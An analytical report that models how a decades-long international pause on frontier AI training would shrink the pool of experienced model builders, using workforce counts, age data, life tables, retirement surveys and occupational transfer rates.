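# How a multi-decade AI pause would shrink the pool of people who can build frontier AI

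## What a decades-long pause would stop, and why the number of builders matters

An AI pause is an enforced stop to training more capable general AI models. It targets frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Only a few companies train them, most of them in the United States and China. Campaigners and researchers have proposed pauses of very different lengths, the longest lasting decades.

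Writing about a pause usually concerns chips, treaties and inspectors. The people who do the work get less attention, although the workforce would change even if nobody decided to change it. During a pause of ten to fifty years, governments could leave the rules alone, guard the chips and replace them as they wear out, and keep the trained models on disk. Meanwhile the experienced builders, the people who did hands-on technical work on training a frontier model before the pause began, would grow old. Nobody seems to have published a model of whether know-how would be lost as these people age, even if the machines and rules stayed the same. The rates such a model would depend on are known at least roughly for other occupations.

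### What building a frontier model involves

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model predicts text well. The adjustments are automatic, but the rest of the work involved in training a model takes experience.

Builders first collect and filter trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Intuition is a poor guide to which text is good. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small model called SmolLM3, notes that scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though one would expect them to be excellent material. Builders then choose the architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts. They usually start from a design that already works and test each change in a small trial run before adopting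 it, knowing that some results will not hold at full size. The main run spreads a single calculation over hundreds or thousands of chips, and things go wrong that no trial run showed. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant, so builders train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems, a stage called post-training. Throughout, they need evaluations, tests that can distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one, and choosing those tests also takes skill.

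Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line that "we can know more than we can tell."

Hugging Face, which trained SmolLM3, says published reports leave out the late-night debugging, the sudden spikes in the error curve, and the subtle bug in the code that splits a model's calculations between chips, which can spoil a run. The SmolLM3 team restarted one training run after a trillion tokens. A paper can record that such a bug existed, but it can hardly convey how someone looks at a curve that is slightly too high and suspects the code rather than the data. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Hugging Face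 calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than a team that trains one a year. By that standard, a twenty-year pause would deprive a team of the practice it needs to improve.

Teams can turn some of their tacit know-how into text that anyone can read, as Hugging Face did, but text may not be enough. Interpreting written instructions usually takes tacit knowledge, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out, and people acquire that knowledge by doing the work beside someone more experienced. Some of it may belong to groups rather than individuals. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed by talking in small, closed groups. If frontier AI works this way, breaking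 up one team could destroy more knowledge than losing the same number of people scattered across the field.

### How long the proposed pauses would last

Most calls to slow AI development seek delays far too short for the builders' ageing to matter. A 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. He spoke of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and made clear that he did not mean a halt to training. Another letter, signed in 2026 by more than 1,300 people who work on frontier AI, asked for an "option to buy time", according to Deseret News.

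In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei offered that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was more polite, but his position is still far from Amodei's. He thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

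The proposal for a pause that could last decades comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people can build such a system safely, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues propose this length because of uncertainty about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably and still not be enough, while leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always end it early. They concede that the political will for such an agreement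 does not yet exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a ban, do not think a halt could last forever. On the book's website, under the heading *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say they expect that, given enough time, researchers would find far cheaper ways to make AI or some rogue actor would get round the ban. Their plan is to hold out for multiple decades while biotechnology produces much more intelligent people, who could then do the job properly. Though they do not dwell on it, this implies that the people restarting AI development would mostly be newcomers, who would have to be taught or teach themselves.

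Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause could last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI by law for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it indefinitely from the start, extend a temporary ban, or regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. Germany extended a temporary ban after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy grew into a phase-out. Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe in a strict sense. He thinks a long pause would probably be harmful on balance, since maintaining one for more than a few decades might require something like a global police state.

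Yudkowsky and Soares think enforcement must eventually fail, and Barnett thinks it could succeed, but with terrible consequences. They all take the supply of people able to build the technology as fixed, but a pause of several decades would shrink it.

### What the MIRI agreement would forbid and allow

The MIRI draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It proposes the following limits, which it describes as best guesses.

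| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The book's website has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same limits on computation. The limits are low enough to ban the training runs for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 operations respectively. Experienced builders therefore could not keep in practice by repeating old work at full scale.

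A cap on computation would not be enough by itself. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that pace, the requirement would shrink by a factor of roughly 59,000 in a decade, and ordinary computers would eventually be sufficient. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A technical body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. The draft forbids governments to encourage or assist banned research, including by supervising, teaching or publishing it.

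Those are the usual ways a craft passes from one generation to the next. It is hard to say how far the ban on teaching would reach. The ban applies to prohibited research, and the technical body would have to decide whether that includes a course on how people trained the models of 2026.

The pause would still allow people to use existing models and do AI research for particular purposes such as drug discovery, climate modelling or industrial automation. Regulators could exempt fields like self-driving vehicles from the limits. Outside the monitored sites, anyone could own a cluster of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Factories could keep making AI chips to replace old ones.

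People could still practice a smaller version of frontier training under a pause on MIRI's terms. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which took about 2×10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). A run of that size would fall in the middle band of the table, so it would be legal if it were approved and used methods already on the list. But the pause would end practice at the scale where, as Hugging Face found, lessons from small experiments sometimes stop applying.

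Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They also warned that if systems could substantially automate AI development, a pause would have to control their use as well as their training. The Indian Express reported that by September 2026 Amodei saw early signs of AI systems improving themselves. A pause starting now would leave more capable systems in place than Scher and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the draft.

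### Why a smaller pool could help or harm

Attrition would make the ban easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but Barnett notes that progress in algorithms comes mostly from small-scale work, which inspectors could hardly detect from a data centre's power use. That work does need skilled people, though. The MIRI draft assumes that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview past researchers and keep track of where they work. As these people retire, inspectors would have fewer to track, and the rogue actor whom Yudkowsky and Soares fear would have fewer to hire each year, and fewer who could train others in secret.

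The same losses would make it harder to end the pause well. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and a single, cautious, globally monitored project. If nobody left had ever watched a large model misbehave in training, it is hard to see who would staff that project or judge whether it was cautious enough. Novices would repeat old mistakes, perhaps on stronger systems. A restart might also come before everyone was ready. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, and its rivals might then have to respond with whatever expertise they still had.

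The losses might also be uneven. A government that meant to cheat could pay a few dozen experienced builders to stay in practice and train apprentices, while countries that complied let theirs move into other work. The complying countries would then be the first to lose the ability to build frontier AI. The draft proposes monitoring former researchers' employment and paying some of them to do peaceful work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. That might stop them from defecting, but it would do little to preserve their skills for a legitimate restart.

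Attrition also complicates one of Barnett's reasons for expecting a pause to drag on. He argues that computing power would pile up during the pause, so lifting it could make capability jump almost overnight, and a society that saw the jump coming might refuse to lift the pause. But the jump requires people who can put all those chips to use at once. With few such people left, capability would rise more slowly, which makes lifting the pause less frightening. Attrition could also make a pause indefinite in a way Barnett doesn't list, if a government decides to restart but lacks the people to do so for at least some years.

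The importance of each of these effects depends on how fast the pool empties and whether anything refills it. Experienced builders would die, retire or change careers, and more would change careers because a pause would outlaw their job. Those who stayed in neighbouring work would face skill decay, the loss of ability to do a task after a period without practice, so someone still listed as an expert might be of little help with a failing training run. Successors, people who learn to build frontier models after the pause began and have no experience from before it, could offset these losses. They would learn from the written record (the papers, technical reports, textbooks, code, logs and internal documents that outlast their authors) and, for a while, from some older colleagues. They would also have whatever AI systems survived the pause, which might explain the work to them or do part of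 it.

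## How many experienced builders there are, and how old they are

Estimates of how many people can build frontier AI run from under 150 to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different groups. A small group has the standing to lead a whole training effort. The frontier laboratories employ several thousand more technical staff. Most machine-learning researchers elsewhere have never worked on a frontier model. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues put the number of people able to do the restricted research at "thousands or tens of thousands", a range that includes the laboratories' staff and many researchers elsewhere.

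### The people a laboratory would trust, and the people it employs

The lowest estimate comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. In a 2025 interview, he said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous computing budget that a frontier model needs. Scher and colleagues think the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. They describe this as a common belief and cite only Luan's remark as evidence.

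Luan's figure is about whom executives would trust. An executive about to spend a fortune on one training run wants someone who has already done it successfully, and few people have had the chance. Many people at the next level down might manage if they had to. His figure is therefore a fair guide to how many people would be given the job today, but it probably understates how many could do it after a pause, when a government might have to take whoever was left.

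To estimate the size of the laboratories' technical staff, Scher and colleagues added up the names credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They rounded the total of 2,708 up to about 5,000 to cover Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to be counted this way, and any other company with enough talent. The method is crude, since Google supplies 42% of the names, and that may reflect how freely it gives credit as much as how many engineers it has.

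A newer count is four times as large. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and applied scientists, but left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing job. It used public information from August 2026, so it may have missed people.

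Hiring since the six models came out explains some of the gap, but most of it is probably because Zeki counted a broader group. An applied scientist at a large technology company can spend years adapting finished models to a product without ever working on a frontier training run. Zeki's count includes that person, who is not an experienced builder. But Zeki counted only current employees, so it leaves out experienced builders who have left their companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to found a startup called Discovery Loop. If a pause had begun the next day, all four would still have been able to train a model. Somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 experienced builders worldwide seems a reasonable guess, but neither count was designed to measure that group.

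The outermost group is much bigger. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and they think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. (About 4.8 million have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course.) Few of these people could rescue a failing training run, but successors would have to come from among them or people like them. The most relevant chipmaking companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. A pause on MIRI's terms would erode chipmaking skills less, because the factories could keep making replacement chips.

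### Staff numbers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories

Total headcounts are a poor guide to the number of builders, and they are getting worse as the companies hire salespeople. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi last updated in November 2025, lists more than 3,000 employees. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources, reported that the company had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. A July 2026 version of the chart (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*) still lists roughly 4,500, so either hiring had fallen behind the plan or nobody had updated the number.

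Figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus allow an estimate of its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year before. It also reports total revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 1,206% more than in the same months of 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue for all of 2025 as $4.59 billion. Together these figures imply revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, and therefore about 5,300 employees. The same calculation for a year earlier gives between 1,800 and 2,100, depending on how much of 2024's revenue arrived in the last quarter. If Anthropic divided by its average headcount over the year, as is common, it now has more than 5,300 employees.

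In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the companies' open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work, including helping customers use the products, made up 31% and 28%. If research made up the same shares of the headcounts above, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315.

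Both numbers are almost certainly too low. Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings show whom a company wants to hire, which can differ a lot from whom it already employs, and that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. In 2025, when OpenAI was smaller, it credited 470 people on GPT-5, about 16% of the roughly 3,000 people it employed that November. Engineers who look after the code and the chips also do much of the work of training, and a company may well advertise those jobs as engineering.

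For Google DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories, author lists are a more direct guide to the number of builders than a payroll would be, although the lists are older. The three Chinese models have 544 names between them, not many more than GPT-5 has alone. These three lists all predate 2026 and leave out ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but they suggest that a laboratory can train a model near the frontier with fewer than 200 credited people. This improves the prospects of restarting with a small team, but it also means that a laboratory of this size could lose most of its know-how if a hundred people took other jobs.

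### How old AI researchers are

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, has the best age data. It matches people who published scientific papers to the US Census Bureau's employment records, and classes someone as an AI researcher if they published more papers in an AI-related field than in any other. It follows the jobs and earnings of the resulting 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021.

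The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over those two decades. In universities it started and ended at 42. Across the whole period and both sectors, the median was 41 for AI researchers and 44 for all scientists. A quarter of the AI researchers were 34 or younger, and a quarter were 50 or older.

The median age of the top tenth of earners in industry fell from 44 to 41, still four years above the median for industry as a whole. If the best-paid people are also the hardest to replace, the few hundred people at the centre of the field would reach retirement a little sooner than the rest.

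These data only loosely represent frontier builders. Akcigit and colleagues count as industry any employer other than a university or similar college, so a hospital's data scientist is grouped with an engineer at Google. They do not separate out the frontier laboratories, so estimating the ages of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic requires extrapolating from industry as a whole. The data also omit people who have never published a paper, probably including many of the engineers who keep large training runs going. Authors who later stop publishing, as many do on joining a company, stay in the data. Some doctoral students are missing because their stipends do not pass through the employment records, which would make the field look slightly older than it is.

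The records also cover only jobs in the United States, so they leave out anyone who worked only in Beijing, Hangzhou or London. They do include many immigrants. In 2011–2021, only 45% of AI researchers in American industry had been born in the United States, and 19% came from China. If a pause put the immigrants out of work, some might go home, and the pool would shift between countries as well as shrink.

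The biggest problem with the data is that they stop in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the labs have hired most of their current staff since then.

### How recently most of them arrived

The field was growing well before the boom. Akcigit and colleagues matched 6,800 AI researchers in the period around 2000 and 34,000 around 2020, a fivefold rise, or roughly 8% a year. Zeki's figures, as Nolan reports them, show much faster growth since 2022, with research and engineering headcount rising by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Nolan puts growth in "hiring" across the whole sector at 23% a year. The arithmetic below assumes she means growth in the number of people employed, though this is not quite clear.

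When a laboratory grows this fast, many of its staff are new. If the workforce grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, the share who joined in the past two years is 1 − 1/(1 + g)².

| | Growth per year | Share who joined in the past two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 84% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 38% |
| Whole sector | 23% | 34% |

People also leave, and replacing them makes the true shares higher. But someone new to a laboratory may already be experienced in the work. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Such moves add to Anthropic's growth without increasing the number of builders worldwide. The figure for the whole sector largely avoids this problem and suggests that about a third of the people in these jobs have been doing them for under two years.

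So if a pause started now, many builders would be early in their careers. That helps in one way, because they would have decades of working life left. But many will have seen only a handful of large training runs, perhaps from one part of the project, and a pause would stop them from seeing more. If Hugging Face is right that people learn this work by doing it, many of the people counted as experienced builders are not very experienced.

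### A model population of 1,000 builders

Estimating how much a pause would shrink the pool of experienced builders requires knowing how many there are of each age when it begins. None of the data sets described above includes those numbers, so this report has to assume the ages. The model population is a hypothetical group of 1,000 experienced builders with a median age of 37. The young variant is the same size, with a median age of 32.

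| Age when the pause begins | Model population | Young variant |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 150 | 350 |
| 32 | 300 | 350 |
| 37 | 300 | 200 |
| 45 | 150 | 80 |
| 55 | 100 | 20 |

The model population has a median age of 37, Akcigit and colleagues' latest figure for industry. Its spread is harder to justify, because they give quartiles only for industry and universities combined. In that combined group, the lower quartile is seven years below the median and the upper quartile is nine years above it. The same spread around a median of 37 would put a quarter of people below 30 and a quarter above 46. The model population has 15% at 27 and 25% at 45 or over, so it is about right at the older end but may have too few people in their twenties.

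The young variant accounts for hiring since 2021, but whether that hiring has made builders so young depends on how fast the workforce grew, because existing staff also aged. Suppose the staff of 2022 averaged 37 and none of them left. By 2026 they would average 41. If the workforce grew at the sector's rate of 23% a year, they would still make up 44% of it, and the overall average would be 37, the same as in the model population, if newcomers averaged 34. For the overall average to be 33, as in the young variant, newcomers would have to average about 26, which is hard to believe. But at OpenAI's growth rate, the staff of 2022 would make up only 7% of the workforce, and the overall average would be 33 if newcomers averaged 32.

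The model population therefore better describes the sector as a whole, with its large, older companies, while the young variant plausibly describes the laboratories that have grown fastest. Because those laboratories train many of the leading models, the age structure of experienced builders may well lie between the two. Experienced builders could also be older than the model population if companies have been recruiting professors for senior posts, but the fall in industry's median age before 2021 suggests otherwise.

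The table uses a group of 1,000. If there are 5,000 experienced builders, every number in it should be five times as large, and the proportions stay the same. For a group as small as Luan's 150, the proportions are less reliable, because a few early deaths or one successful startup could change them noticeably.

A five-year difference in age hardly matters in a short pause, but it can determine whether a typical builder is still working at the end of a long one. After thirty years, the median member of the model population would be 67, and the median member of the young variant would be 62.

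## Death and retirement

Most people are still alive at 67, but many have stopped working. Death would therefore shrink the pool of experienced builders only slightly in the first thirty years of a pause. Retirement would come later and remove nearly everyone within about ten years. The counts of builders below come from applying published rates to the assumed ages of the model population.

### Reading a life table

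A life table follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and lists how many are still alive at each birthday. Demographers write l(x) for the number alive at age x. The survival rate, the share of people aged a who are still alive t years later, is

S(a, t) = l(a + t) / l(a)

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) is the newest official American table. In it, 96,997 of 100,000 newborns reach 37, the median age of the model population, and 81,918 reach 67. A 37-year-old therefore has an 84.5% chance (81,918/96,997) of being alive after a thirty-year pause.

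| Length of pause | Age reached | l(x) at that age | Survival rate from 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 94,717 | 97.6% |
| 20 years | 57 | 90,574 | 93.4% |
| 30 years | 67 | 81,918 | 84.5% |
| 40 years | 77 | 66,086 | 68.1% |
| 50 years | 87 | 36,781 | 37.9% |

Deaths accelerate because the annual risk of death rises from 0.18% at age 37 to 1.5% at 67 and 9.9% at 87. Fewer than 7% of 37-year-olds die in the first twenty years, but 30% die in the last ten years.

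Repeating the calculation for each age in the model population gives 972 people alive after ten years, 919 after twenty, 817 after thirty, 640 after forty and 394 after fifty. After thirty years, 92% of those who were 27 at the start are alive, compared with 48% of those who were 55.

### Correcting for income and education

These national rates overstate mortality among builders, who are richer and better educated than most Americans. In IHME's *Q&A* (2025), Laura Dwyer-Lindgren reports that American college graduates live 10.7 years longer on average than people who did not finish high school. Princeton University's *Life expectancy falling for adults without a bachelor’s degree* (2021) reports Anne Case and Angus Deaton's finding that mortality had risen since 2010 among people without a degree and fallen among people with one. But the gap in life expectancy between builders and the average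 American is much smaller than the gap between graduates and people who left school early.

In *Mortality by Career-Average Earnings Level*, Bosley (2024) sorted retired American workers into fifths by their average earnings over a career. In 2020, men aged 65 to 74 in the top fifth died at 52% of the average rate for retired men their age. For men aged 85 to 89, the figure was 81%. Bosley suggests the advantage shrinks with age because the less healthy members of the poorer groups have already died, so the survivors are more alike. The advantage is smaller among women, perhaps because a married woman's own earnings are a poor guide to how well off she was.

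At national death rates for men, a 37-year-old man has an 81.0% chance of living another thirty years. Multiplying death rates by some number raises the chance of survival to the power of that number. For a man in the top fifth, whose death rates are 0.52 times the national ones, the chance is therefore 0.810^0.52, or 89.6%.

The "high earners" columns below multiply the national death rates for men by Bosley's ratios for men, on the guess that most builders are men. They use 52% of the national rate for all ages under 75, although the study covers nobody under 62. After age 90, they use the national rates unadjusted.

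| Length of pause | Model population, national rates | Model population, high earners | Young variant, national rates | Young variant, high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 972 | 981 | 979 | 986 |
| 20 years | 919 | 946 | 943 | 961 |
| 30 years | 817 | 870 | 871 | 912 |
| 40 years | 640 | 717 | 736 | 809 |
| 50 years | 394 | 473 | 511 | 604 |

The corrected numbers are probably still a little low. Some builders are women, who live longer. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, a 37-year-old woman has an 88% chance of surviving thirty years, compared with 80% for a man. Bosley also left out people who had drawn disability benefits before retiring. They tend to die younger, so the gap between high earners and the whole population should be wider than the gap among retired workers.

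Both sets of rates also leave out medical progress. Arias and colleagues publish a period table, which holds the death rate at each age where it stood in 2024. A cohort table follows people born in one year through the death rates of their own lifetimes, which requires forecasting the later rates. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) gives life expectancy on both bases. At 2026 death rates, a 65-year-old can expect another 19.7 years. Bye and colleagues forecast that someone aged 37 in 2026 can expect another 22.1 years on turning 65 in 2054. Most people have stopped working by that age, so the extra 2.4 years would increase the number of builders alive more than the number at work. Death rates can also rise, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when American life expectancy at birth fell from 78.7 years in 2019 to 76.3 in 2021 (Bye, Morgan and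 Morris, 2026).

### When builders would reach retirement age

The simplest way to add retirement is to assume that everyone retires at 65. If no one died, 900 of the 1,000 builders would still be under 65 after ten years, 750 after twenty, 450 after thirty and none after forty.

The drop comes late because the builders are young when the pause begins, and it is sudden because they are close in age. Three-quarters of the model population are between 27 and 37. Those aged 37 reach 65 in year 28, those aged 32 in year 33 and those aged 27 in year 38, so 750 people retire within a decade. An occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 65 would lose a quarter of its original members every ten years. AI builders' ages are less evenly spread because the field has recruited so fast. A real workforce would decline more smoothly than the model's five age groups, but most of the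 decline would fall in the same ten years.

Moving the cut-off from 65 to 70 delays each retirement by five years. Before deaths are subtracted, all 1,000 people are under the limit after ten years, 900 after twenty, 750 after thirty, 150 after forty and none after fifty. The choice of cut-off matters more than the correction for high earners' lower death rates. After thirty years, the later cut-off adds 300 people before deaths are subtracted, while the correction adds 53, of whom only about 15 are under 65.

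The better cut-off depends partly on education. The National Science Foundation's *Retirement age for individuals with highest degree in S&E* (2008) gives the first age at which more than half of American science and engineering graduates had left the labour force in 2003. It was 65 for those with a bachelor's degree, 66 for those with a master's and 70 for those with a doctorate. Most had stopped working full-time about four years earlier. So 65 is a fair cut-off for an engineer who started work straight after a bachelor's degree, and 70 is better for a researcher with a doctorate.

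People don't have to stop working at a fixed age, though. In Science and Engineering Indicators' *Older S&E degree holders working full time, by age and degree level* (2006), 84.9% of doctorate holders work full time at 55 and 75.7% at 60. For bachelor's degree holders, the share falls from 77.6% to 62.7% between those ages.

*Retirement Experiences of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (Chang, Selfa and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for doctorate holders, based on a 2023 government survey of people with American research doctorates in science, engineering or health. Among those living in the United States, the share who had retired and were not working was 16.3% at ages 61 to 65, 41.8% at 66 to 70 and 58.8% at 71 to 75. The last column below applies these shares to the model population, counting everyone under 61 as working and everyone over 75 as retired.

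| Length of pause | Not retired, cut-off at 65 | Not retired, cut-off at 70 | Not retired, survey rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 900 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 20 years | 750 | 900 | 920 |
| 30 years | 450 | 750 | 640 |
| 40 years | 0 | 150 | 210 |
| 50 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Before deaths; survey figures rounded to the nearest ten.)

Gradual retirement makes the drop in the workforce less steep but does not change when it happens. Two-thirds of the people still working thirty years into the pause are no longer working ten years later.

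The survey rates may overstate how long builders would keep working. Many doctorate holders are professors, and American universities have been unable to make professors retire at a fixed age since the 1990s. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, attribute more than half of the rise in professors' average age to later retirement. A tenured professor can keep the same job at 72, but a builder whose job was abolished by a treaty at 37 would need to have found another one worth keeping that long.

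### Early retirement on company shares

Some builders could afford to retire long before 65, because frontier AI companies pay partly in shares, which have made some of their staff rich. A pause would take away the work that might have kept them from retiring. There seem to be no published data on how early such people retire. Chang and colleagues found that 73.6% of doctoral scientists and engineers who had ever retired cited sufficient income as one reason, but this doesn't show how many people with enough money keep working.

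Widespread early retirement would bring the worst of the losses forward by more than a decade, and would matter far more than mortality. If every builder retired at 50, 750 of the 1,000 would still be working after ten years, 150 after twenty and none after thirty. If half retired at 50 and the rest at 65, 825 would still be working after ten years, 450 after twenty, 225 after thirty and none after forty.

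It seems unlikely that everyone would retire at 50. Staff who joined in the past two years may not own many shares yet, and a pause would probably make those shares less valuable, since the companies could no longer sell better models each year. Long-serving staff are more likely to have sold shares already and would keep that money, so a laboratory could lose its most experienced people first. But some people who could afford to retire would probably keep working because they enjoy it.

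### Calling retired builders back

A government that wanted to restart development could recruit retirees as well as people with jobs, because retirement is often reversible. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of retired doctoral scientists and engineers had worked for pay again. Of those who went back, 65.7% said they wanted a professional identity, 57.5% wanted extra income, and 38.8% said someone had asked them to stay on or return. Among the fully retired, 95% said they could work at least part time if needed. This also weakens the worry about early retirement, because a builder who retires at 50 would be only 70 after a twenty-year pause.

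If recalling retirees works up to age 75, the oldest age in the survey, it would be most valuable in a pause of about forty years. By then all of the original 1,000 would be over 65. If nobody had died, 450 of them would be under 75, and allowing for deaths, roughly 360 to 390 would be. Some would refuse or be too ill, but several hundred would still be worth asking. After fifty years, the youngest would be 77 and nobody would be within the age limit.

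Recalling retirees might bring back fewer working hours than these numbers suggest. Among people aged 55 to 75 who had retired and taken another job, 63.1% worked part time. Part-time work may be enough to advise a younger team, but a training run can fail at any hour and may need someone's full attention for weeks.

Retired builders might also be badly out of practice. Only 35.8% of the fully retired had done anything professional related to their doctorate in the past year, and nearly half of those had spent less than 50 hours on it. About 71% of retirees who had returned to work were in science, engineering or a related occupation, so many of them had kept up at least some of their skills.

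## Career change and fading skills

Estimates based on death and retirement alone assume that people stay in one occupation until they are old. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to forecast job openings on much the same assumption, but dropped that method because the results were implausible. *Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018) showed that the old method implied people stayed in the same occupation for an average of about 42 years, nearly a whole career. Many people leave much sooner, and a pause would give AI builders an unusually good reason to leave.

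### How often people leave computing jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts two ways of leaving an occupation. Its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* defines a labour-force exit as when someone stops working or looking for work for at least four months, as most retirees do. It defines a transfer as a move to a job in a different major group, a broad class of occupations such as management or sales. For 2016–26, the bureau projected that 4.7% of all workers would leave the labour force each year and 6.4% would transfer.

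Software developers leave much less often. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which draws on the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics *Employment Projections* (2026), gives 95,300 openings a year and 174,700 additional jobs over 2025–35. Growth therefore accounts for about 17,500 openings a year, and the other 77,800 replace people who leave. That means 4.3% of an average workforce of about 1.8 million developers leave each year, counting exits and transfers together. The same calculation from the 2024–34 figures in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 4.8%.

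Exits probably make up a little over one percentage point of this, since few people stop working before their late fifties. That leaves roughly 3% a year for transfers.

Computer and information research scientists do work closer to building frontier AI, but there are far fewer of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 38,600 in 2025 and expects 47,000 in 2035. Survey samples for small occupations are unreliable, so the Bureau estimates every occupation's transfer rate with a statistical model that accounts for workers' age, education, industry and other characteristics.

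Age matters most in that model. The Bureau of Labor Statistics took one survey respondent, a woman in her late fifties with a bachelor's degree and a healthcare job, and changed her characteristics one at a time. A man otherwise like her would have a 4.2% chance of transferring each year in his late twenties, 2.5% in his late thirties and 1.5% in his late fifties. Older workers have more to lose by starting again. But education makes computing workers more likely to transfer. If the same woman worked in computing, her chance would be 2.6% with a bachelor's degree and 4.1% with a doctorate.

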